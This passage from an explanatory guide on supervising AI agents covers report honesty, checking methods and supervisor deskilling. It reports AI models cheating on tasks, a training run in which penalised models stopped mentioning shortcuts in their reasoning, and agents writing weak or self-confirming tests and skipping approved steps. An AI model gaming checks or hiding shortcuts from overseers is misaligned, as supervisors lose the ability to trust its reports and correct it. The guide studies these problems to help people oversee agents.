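Because few everyday tasks are impossible, the share of everyday reports that hide a failure of this kind will be far below 37.5%. The last two columns make a more useful comparison. An instruction not to cheat cut the newer model's rate by about half in one test and by more than two thirds in the other, but the older model cheated more in one of the tests when told not to. A manager can add "If you can't do this as I've described it, stop and tell me how far you got" in a few seconds, and with recent models it may well help. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December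 report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### When training discourages admissions

Developers can penalise a model for taking shortcuts during training, but the penalty may teach it not to mention them. Google estimated this effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, such a penalty reached the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting or answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

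During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features in its solutions are an accurate guide, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46.

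Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. In the second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The evidence that the penalty also led to more shortcuts is weaker, because the passage Cheng quotes gives no figure for shortcuts in the second run.

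Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already argued that written reasoning was an imperfect record even without such a penalty. Written reasoning also isn't the same as a report to a supervisor, but the same incentive could affect reports. If the people or programs that grade a model in training prefer accounts of success, the model can get a better grade by succeeding more often or by admitting fewer failures.

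Supervisors can make a similar mistake on a small scale. Suppose the manager dislikes the long lists of problems in her agents' reports and rewrites her standing instructions until the lists get shorter. She can't tell from the reports whether the agents now have fewer problems or are just reporting fewer of them. To find out, she would have to check a random sample of results from before and after the change.

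### What developers ask of their models

The two companies whose models appear most often in these studies have both published what they expect of them. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional. These include doing careful work even if nobody will check it. They also include being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made, which covers most of what a good report should contain.

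The constitution also covers long autonomous work. Anthropic expects Claude to meet obstacles such as a failed test or a refused permission, and asks it to be wary of talking itself into cheating or into believing that a safeguard doesn't apply. Anthropic would much rather Claude report that it sees no way to do the task as specified than bypass the safeguard. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight.

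OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. One of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on.

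A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers human oversight. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that models should make errors and risks visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that models should make their actions easy to follow and flag any disagreement with a decision. They also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, which matters when an agent starts subagents.

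OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that a model working autonomously should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world side effects. Each detail it fills in is an assumption, so the "Assumed" part of the report becomes more important. OpenAI's older Spec (2025) already listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need among the ways to limit harm from a model's errors.

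Mowshowitz regrets that users can now override the principle "Control and communicate side effects", which only OpenAI could previously alter. The change may matter little in practice, because users could already permit particular side effects. Still, a supervisor who tells an agent to deliver only the result may give up information she would have wanted.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen points out. OpenAI's own evaluations scored the later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, but a score across so many principles doesn't show how often a model gives an honest account of an hour's work. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow their developers' specifications.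 Epoch's experiment adds a little evidence, which is discouraging. Claude Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, even though it came out after the constitution.

### What helps a reader judge

Besides being honest, a report has to change what its reader does. Most experiments on this use short questions rather than reports on long tasks, but they test several of the same elements.

An agent can help people judge its work by saying when it is unsure, and the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a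 weaker effect that was not statistically significant. An agent should therefore write "I could not confirm these two orders" rather than "some orders may be subject to change".

Even a well-placed doubt helps only if the reader can act on it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had people predict, with an AI's help, whether someone earned more than a certain income. People who saw how confident the AI was in each prediction relied on it more when its confidence was high. But their final decisions were no more accurate, perhaps because they knew little that the AI didn't. The product manager is in a better position because she knows about the January price rise, and a line about the price list shows her where to use that knowledge.

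Explanations are riskier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions using an AI's responses. Some responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues had a similar effect.

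The length of an explanation can mislead too. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Longer explanations raised these estimates even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A page about how thoroughly the agent worked may therefore make the manager trust the forecast more than she should, and so may the table of six parts if the agent pads it.

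In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources. A link to the exact line of a price list should help a manager more than a link to a folder, since she can open it in seconds, though it helps her less if she takes the link's presence as proof.

People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. An agent that leaves contradictions out of its final summary removes a clue that its answer may be wrong. If two contracts give different renewal dates for the same supplier, the agent should report both dates and say which one it chose.

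An agent could also report how well it has done on similar tasks. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a model had been on earlier data, then let them see how it did on new cases. Both the stated accuracy and the performance people saw affected how much they trusted the model. A figure for past performance can therefore affect trust, but it helps only if it is correct and comes from the same kind of task.

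*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes producing such cues automatically and showing them before the work begins. The method sorts requests into 30 types by meaning, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same request. For each type, it calculates how often each model wins and how often people call a tie. A user would see the task type and could correct it. The system would then pick the model with the best record. If ties are common for that type, the system would take extra precautions, such as asking a question or having a second model audit the work.

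Gu found that knowing the type of task improved predictions of which reply people would prefer and how difficult a request was. The study didn't test whether the cues help people delegate better, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A win shows that someone preferred a reply, which is weak evidence that the reply was correct. People may also call a tie when two replies are equally good, so a high tie rate could make an easy type of task look risky. All the requests were single messages, so a model's record on them may not predict how it handles an hour of work.

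The manager's own record of checked results avoids most of these problems. A line at the top of the report such as "3 of the last 40 forecasts you checked had a fault, each time in the prices" would give her an estimate of q × d for her usual check and a place to start looking. The tool should take that line from her record rather than from the agent, because an agent that reviews its own work leniently would probably report fewer faults.

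## Checking finished work

A good report helps the product manager decide where to look, but the agent that wrote it may have misjudged its own work, so at some point she has to open the forecast itself. The checking rule helps her decide whether a check is worth the effort, but to use it she needs to know which faults each kind of check can find.

### Why reading everything fails

Agents write much faster than people read. An agent can solve a programming problem in the time a careful reader might take to read the problem statement. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, timed two models on 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 86 seconds to write a solution, and GPT-5.5 took 39.

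The gap grows when several agents run all day. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that an Anthropic engineer who read for 40 hours would get through only 9% of the text that agents produce for them in a week. Someone in finance would need 43 hours to read a week's output, but that assumes a speed for following the text, not for comparing its figures with anything. If checking takes four times as long as reading, the finance employee would need 172 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

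Review has slowed at companies that use a lot of AI. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers who use Faros' platform. Developers completed 34% more tasks, but the median review took five times as long, bugs per developer rose by 54%, and 31% more code changes were merged without review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* adds that the average review time only about doubled. A few very long reviews can dominate an average, so ordinary reviews seem to have slowed the most. Other things may have changed at these companies as they adopted AI, so the figures don't prove that AI caused the delays.

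Evidence from public software projects is more mixed. Developers propose changes as pull requests, which a project merges if it accepts them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, perhaps because agents' changes are narrower. Yet *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both can be true if projects merge many small changes quickly and the changes that people discuss need more correction.

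People have also become less willing to merge agents' work unread. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. However, the developer who had run the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The corresponding figure for human work was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

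Some faults are found only after the work is accepted. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and confirmed that 4.5% needed a later fix, half of them within the first week. The true fault rate was probably higher, because faults that nobody noticed within the 30 days weren't counted. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. The data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better.

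### What developers do instead

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers, all but one of whom used agents several times a week. The developers oversaw their agents in four ways: setting limits before a task, working out a plan with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the finished work. They rarely watched the agent run, and had the most to say about reviewing its work.

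Reviewing was hard partly because the code was unfamiliar. One developer compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. An agent that fixes one thing may also change several others, so the developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix.

Users relied on four shortcuts to check finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the results for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. Relying on the plan is risky because agents sometimes skip approved steps. Skimming can expose a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it can miss an outdated price, which looks just like a current one.

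The most developed argument was for relying on tests. One participant suggested that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. That could work, but somebody would have to be sure the tests captured everything the designer wanted.

Some developers checked the work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that other systems depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype built only for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and her co-authors regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much there is to read. But 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews are weaker evidence of how people review the results of several long sessions.

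A supervisor who can't read everything can choose among six kinds of check.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Results that break a rule someone has written down | Missing rules and wrong expected answers | Seconds to run, but longer to work out the right answers |
| Tracing claims to sources | Invented or misquoted facts | Omissions, and sources that are wrong or out of date | Perhaps a minute per claim if the agent links each one |
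| Redoing a small part | A wrong method or wrong inputs | Faults confined to the other parts | Some minutes, and the skill to do the work |
| Inspecting the riskiest parts | Faults where they would do most harm | Faults in parts that seemed safe | Knowing where the danger lies |
| Review by a second agent | Many factual slips and contradictions | Whatever both agents misunderstand | A little money, and time to rule out false alarms |
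| Full human review | Anything the reviewer knows enough to recognise | Gaps in the reviewer's knowledge or attention | The most time, often a colleague's |

### Automatic tests

An automatic test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. Once a test exists, the supervisor can repeat it after every correction with almost no effort. Other kinds of work can be tested too. For example, the product manager can check that the contracts list includes all sixty contracts, which would reveal a missing one that she could never find by tracing the dates on the list.

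Checking an agent's work becomes a problem when the agent also supplies the expected results, which software testers call the oracle. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists 12 ways of relying too much on agents that test software. One is accepting the oracle without good grounds. An engineer may also accept the agent's choice of what to test, its claim about what a test demonstrates, or its assurance that another agent handled part of the job.

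Suppose the firm's rule is to lock an account after three wrong passwords in a row, but the password agent understands it as three wrong passwords in total. It writes code that counts this way, then a test in which a customer enters two wrong passwords, the right one, and another wrong one. The test expects the account to be locked, so it passes, although under the firm's rule the account should still be open. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) calls this a common-mode failure, meaning that the code and the test are both wrong because they come from the same misreading. More tests from that agent would not reveal the mistake.

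Enoiu's list comes from theory rather than observation, but other studies show that weak tests are common. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found evidence in 11.1% of runs that the agent had kept a faulty expected result, so its tests could pass while the program still contained an error. It found no sign in 55.7% of runs that the agent had measured how much of the code its tests reached.

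Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files. In 80.2% of them, the agent added no check of the output or only a weak one, such as confirming that a value exists. That figure overstates the problem, because some of the files already contained better checks. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These data also end in July 2025, but they show why passing every test can be little evidence that the code works.

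Even an agent that understands the task perfectly may leave gaps in its tests. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small programs and tests for them, five times each. All 15 programs were correct. Sion and April then ran the tests on reference versions of the programs with 46 planted faults, and the tests caught 85.1%. One program had to recognise a repeated payment request from the same user even after a new login. The agent handled this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed the planted fault that broke it. Because the code was always correct, the experiment couldn't show how often an agent misreads a task and repeats the mistake in both its code and its tests. When that happens, the tests would probably catch a smaller share of faults.

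Some agents write tests before code, which may help them clarify what the code should do. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5 mini, letting it revise both the tests and the code. It completed 78.2% of tasks correctly, compared with 61.3% for a standard agent using the same model. But the tests still reflected the agent's own understanding, and another model sometimes stopped before its code passed its tests. The supervisor should therefore get the test results directly from the tool that ran them.

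The best protection is an expected result that the agent didn't produce. The manager can write three examples of the lockout rule herself, with the right answer for each, before she sees the agent's tests. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written by AI, recommends comparing results with something the agent didn't write, because code that reads back its own data can be wrong in the same way both times. It also recommends testing the system from end to end, which for the password fix means going through a reset as a customer would.

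### Tracing, redoing and inspecting

Ding and colleagues' survey of research agents lists several reasons why a claim in an agent's paper may not hold up, including invented citations, runs that nobody can reproduce, comparisons with weak alternatives, and results picked from many attempts. Looking up the reference would expose an invented citation, and repeating the experiment would expose a result that doesn't reproduce, but neither check would show that the agent had chosen a weak method for comparison. A supervisor therefore needs to think about how a result could be wrong before choosing a check.

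Tracing works best when claims are separate and each has a precise link to its source. If six of the sixty renewal dates are wrong, the manager has a 68% chance of finding at least one by tracing ten at random. If only one is wrong, the chance is 17%. She should trace every date where a missed renewal would be expensive and sample the rest. In the forecast, hundreds of prices may come from the same list, so she can trace one or two and then spend her time checking whether the list is current.

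Redoing a small part of the work tests the agent's method as well as its facts. The manager might calculate April revenue for one product, using a price list from the sales director, before she looks at the agent's figure. If the agent used last year's prices, the two figures will differ, revealing a fault that affects every product. If she took the price list from the agent's folder instead, she would repeat the mistake and the figures would match. Asking the agent to rerun the forecast has the same weakness. Redoing one product also won't catch a wrong quantity in another.

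Someone checking an agent's work should start with any step that everything else depends on. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified those compounds. If the identification was wrong, the reported successes could be wrong too, even if every other step was done well.

A result's appearance is a poor guide to where the faults are. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using information available at the time of merging, and found them almost identical overall. Within a project, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits, or saved steps, had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Work that took the agent many attempts may therefore deserve a closer look, but the possible harm should count for more. A short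 change to the lockout rule affects every customer, so it deserves a closer check than a long rewrite of the help page, where the worst fault might be a confusing sentence.

### Review by a second agent

A second agent can read everything in minutes, but it may miss the same faults as the first check. If two independent checks each catch 60% of faults, 16% remain (0.4 × 0.4). If the second catches only 20% of what the first missed, 32% remain (0.4 × 0.8). The second check's usefulness depends on its catch rate for faults the first check missed, which can be far below its overall catch rate.

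*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in typical groups of people. Those models are no longer current, but if a manager asks three companies' models to predict next year's sales, their agreement shouldn't reassure her much.

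In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a second review caught more of the errors the first had missed when a different model did it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. When Claude reviewed them in a fresh session, it found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, 35 of which Claude had also found. GPT-5.4 therefore caught 29 of the 94 errors Claude had missed, or 31%, compared with 43% of all the errors. A second review by Claude caught only 8 of the 94, or 9%. Claude's first review and GPT-5.4's review together still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

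A second review by the same model can be almost as useful as one by a different model. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, while one each by GPT-5.4 and Claude found 82. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. But Song matched findings to errors automatically, partly by Korean keywords, which may have undercounted Claude's findings because many of its reviews were in English.

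Sion and April's experiment gives less support for switching models. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had not seen the first copy's conversation, wrote tests that caught 95.4% of the planted faults, while the first copy's own tests caught 85.1%. GPT-5.5 in the same role as the second copy also caught 85.1%. The second copy had help that the first did not, including extra rounds and examples of faults its tests had missed, so some of the improvement may have come from more work rather than independence. But it began by writing tests from the specification alone, and reviewers who did this raised at least one question about an ambiguity in 91.1% of runs. Such a question might have exposed the two readings of "three wrong passwords".

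A reviewer can also make work worse by rewriting it. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewing model read a draft and produced the final program, but could not run the code. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the draft and which reviewed it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Cost per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 | 39 |
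| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 | 112 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.23 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 | 118 |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, 26 tasks went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, 3 improved and 13 got worse. Claude working alone cost about half as much as the best pairing and was at least as accurate. A supervisor should therefore consider giving the whole task to the better model before paying for a second agent. A second agent that only lists faults is safer, because it leaves a correct result unchanged while the supervisor decides what to do.

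Those lists include many false alarms. On average, only about 28% of the findings in a GPT-5.4 review matched an error Song had planted, although some of the others may have been real faults. Labels such as "critical" helped only a little, because reviewers from a different company than the writer attached them to 70% of their correct findings and 55% of their incorrect ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and more elaborate instructions can make them do so more often. In Sion and April's study, the fresh copy's tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs if nobody had investigated the failures.

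Whether a second review is worth reading depends partly on how many faults it catches that the first one missed. Suppose 5% of forecasts contain a fault, and the manager's own check, which catches 60% of faults, finds nothing. The chance of a fault is then about 2.1%. If a second agent catches 60% of the faults she missed, spending three minutes reading its findings is worthwhile when a missed fault would waste more than about 240 minutes. If it catches only 20% of them, the threshold is about 730 minutes. These figures leave out the time she would spend ruling out false alarms.

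A second agent checking the work should get the original instruction and the result, but not the first agent's report, and it should give evidence for each fault it lists. Omissions need a separate check, because GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the factual errors in Song's experiment but only 21% of the omissions.

### Full human review

A human reviewer can use knowledge that isn't in any file. The manager knows that prices went up in January, and a lawyer may know that a supplier interprets a clause in its own way. But a person who reviews all the work may not check it carefully, and some reviewers are slow to start.

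*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months of 2025. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes time in the queue, so the increase suggests a growing backlog rather than slower reading. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%.

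Approval may have risen because reviewers read less carefully or because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, so they can't rule out either explanation. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found rising approval, but not the predicted shift towards lower-effort comments. As with permission prompts, planting a few known faults would be a better test of how carefully people review than the approval rate is.

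A full review takes a lot of attention, so it makes sense to reserve it for work where a fault would be serious and simpler checks would probably miss it. The reviewer should know the subject and have the original instruction. After a correction, comparing the new version with the old one is usually quicker than reviewing everything again, because the comparison shows all the agent's changes, including any that nobody asked for.

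### Random sampling for low-stakes work

At the other extreme, some results aren't worth checking one by one. The manager's agents might produce 40 summaries of customer feedback a week, and she could correct any of them later without much harm. She can use them all immediately and check a random sample thoroughly.

Suppose two of the 40 summaries contain a fault and she checks ten, finding any fault in the ones she opens. The chance that her sample includes neither faulty summary is

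(30/40) × (29/39) ≈ 0.56

because both faults must fall among the 30 summaries she leaves out. She therefore has a 44% chance of finding at least one. Over four such weeks, the chance rises to about 90% (1 − 0.56⁴). With five checks a week, the figures would be 24% and 66%. If her thorough check misses one fault in ten, ten checks a week would give her 40% and 87%.

Sampling can reveal that an agent has a problem, but it doesn't catch every fault. On average, the ten checks find one of the four faulty summaries produced every two weeks, and the other three get through. That is acceptable for feedback summaries but not for changes to customers' accounts.

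The sample has to be random for the calculation to hold. If the manager opens the first summaries, or those about products she likes, she may never see the kind that goes wrong. She could number the 40 summaries and have a spreadsheet pick ten at random. She shouldn't tell the agent which ones she will check before it does the work, and she should check any summary that looks suspicious in addition to the ten, rather than in place of one of them.

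When a reviewer finds a fault, she should look for its cause before deciding whether it matters. A misspelled name may be a one-off. If the agent left every complaint written in Spanish out of the summaries she checked, it probably did the same in many of those she didn't open, and she should check all of that week's Spanish messages.

### One day's checks

Here is how the manager might check a day's work by her agents. The times are invented. She has already tested the password fix on a copy of the customer database.

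| Time | Result | Check | Her minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | Sales forecast, which the board needs by noon | Compare the price list with the sales director's, redo one product's April revenue, and look at the two largest orders | 20 |
| 11:50 | Password fix | Run her own three lockout examples, then start a second agent that lists faults while she has lunch | 5 |
| 1:00 | Contracts list | Count all 60 contracts, then trace the five most expensive and ten random others | 20 |
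| 1:20 | Password fix | Read the second agent's findings and ask a developer to review the code in full | 10 |
| 1:30 | Comparison of box suppliers | Trace every charge for the recommended supplier and recalculate its total | 10 |
| 3:00 | Help page on resetting a password | Follow the steps with a test account, using the reviewed fix | 5 |
| 4:00 | Twelve feedback summaries | Compare three random ones with the customers' messages | 15 |

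These checks take her 85 minutes, plus perhaps half an hour of the developer's time. Checking all 17 results for half an hour each would have taken eight and a half hours. She checks the forecast first because she can't take it back once the board has it. She leaves the help page until the developer has checked the password fix, because a correction to the fix could make the page's instructions wrong.

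When a check finds an error, the schedule has to change. If a check at 11:40 shows that the forecast uses last year's prices, she should tell the board it will be late, give the agent the current price list, and redo the April calculation on the new version. She should also find out whether any other result used the old list. If the developer finds a fault in the password code at two, the agent can correct it that afternoon, but then the developer has to compare the two versions and the manager has to run her lockout examples again. That may push the release to the next morning.

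## How long use affects the supervisor's attention and skill

Most of the checks in the product manager's day depend on what she learned by doing the work herself. She can recalculate April revenue because she built these forecasts for years before she had agents. If she never builds another, she may catch a smaller share of the agent's faults. She won't see this in her record of checks, because finding fewer faults makes the agent seem to have improved.

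### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, describes how designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator mostly watches the system, and has to take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the cause requires an understanding of the process. According to *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog summary of the paper, that understanding develops best through use and feedback, which the operator may no longer get. Automation therefore leaves people to handle abnormal cases without the ordinary ones that would have prepared them.

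Operators also need to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out. Someone who has to step in during a failure doesn't have that time.

The first operators of automated plants could cope because they had learned to do the work by hand. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Bainbridge's warning that they were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The paper raises the same concern about cybersecurity, where AI may take over the entry-level tasks that newcomers used to learn from.

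A manager who delegates to AI agents loses practice in almost the same way as a plant operator. She also lacks a picture of the work, since she opens each forecast without having seen how the agent built it. But she mostly doesn't face the operator's time pressure. A chemical reaction continues while the operator looks for the cause of a problem, whereas a forecast can often wait a day, and she can ask a colleague or a second agent for help. Errors are harder for her to notice, though, because a plant in trouble usually sets off an alarm, while a forecast built on old prices looks finished. Agents also don't always leave people the hardest work. An agent may get every formula right and miss the January price rise, an omission she can spot without any practice in building forecasts.

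### Failing to learn a skill

The manager might lose a skill she already has, while a new analyst at her firm who has always delegated forecasts might never acquire it. Most experiments so far concern people in the analyst's position.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised study for Anthropic with 52 developers. None had used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, and they had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

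The developers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic's summary gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% and 67%.) They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned this from their own errors. The median developer without AI had to resolve three errors, compared with one for the median developer with AI.

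More than half of the developers had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so being good at programming evidently didn't ensure that people learned something new while an assistant did the work for them.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four developers who let it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because agents require even less of the person, which is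 plausible but wasn't tested in the study.

Students who used AI for a coding task remembered less than those who didn't, and the gap seems to last for at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on the task and those without it scored 69%. On a test of what they remembered, the students with AI scored 41% and the others 53%. After 48 hours, the scores were 39% and 52%. Neither group forgot much between the two tests, so the students who used AI seem to have taken in less to begin with.

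*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which unrestricted AI help improved pupils' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A tutor designed to guide pupils largely prevented this drop.

Good work done with AI help can hide a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their assisted scores overstated what they could do alone. The manager therefore can't judge the analyst's skill from forecasts made with an agent.

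### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse after AI is introduced comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The doctors worked at four Polish centres and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI. Afterwards, in examinations done without AI, the rate was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

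Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, because the study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Osmani also questioned whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

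Habits can change quickly. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with AI. After the AI was removed, the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems, a smaller share than the control group. Since adults don't forget fractions within one sitting, the AI group probably made less effort, or the control group had warmed up by working unaided.

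A Norwegian trial then looked at what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
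| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a later rate anywhere between about 23%, which would be a fall, and about 31%, which would be a rise. A lasting drop as large as the Polish one would therefore probably have shown up, but a smaller one might not have. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Polyps of that size are also a rougher measure than adenomas.

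Pedersen and colleagues think that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear after people give up the tool. That would be little help to the product manager, who plans to keep using agents and so will always be checking work in the same situation as the Polish doctors.

In both studies the doctor still did the whole examination while the AI marked suspicious spots on the screen. Someone who delegates a forecast stops building it, and so loses far more practice. Pilots who fly mostly on automation may be a closer comparison. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite research in which such pilots kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Checking an agent's work consists almost entirely of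 thinking. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well someone flew an approach by hand.

### Fatigue from supervising AI

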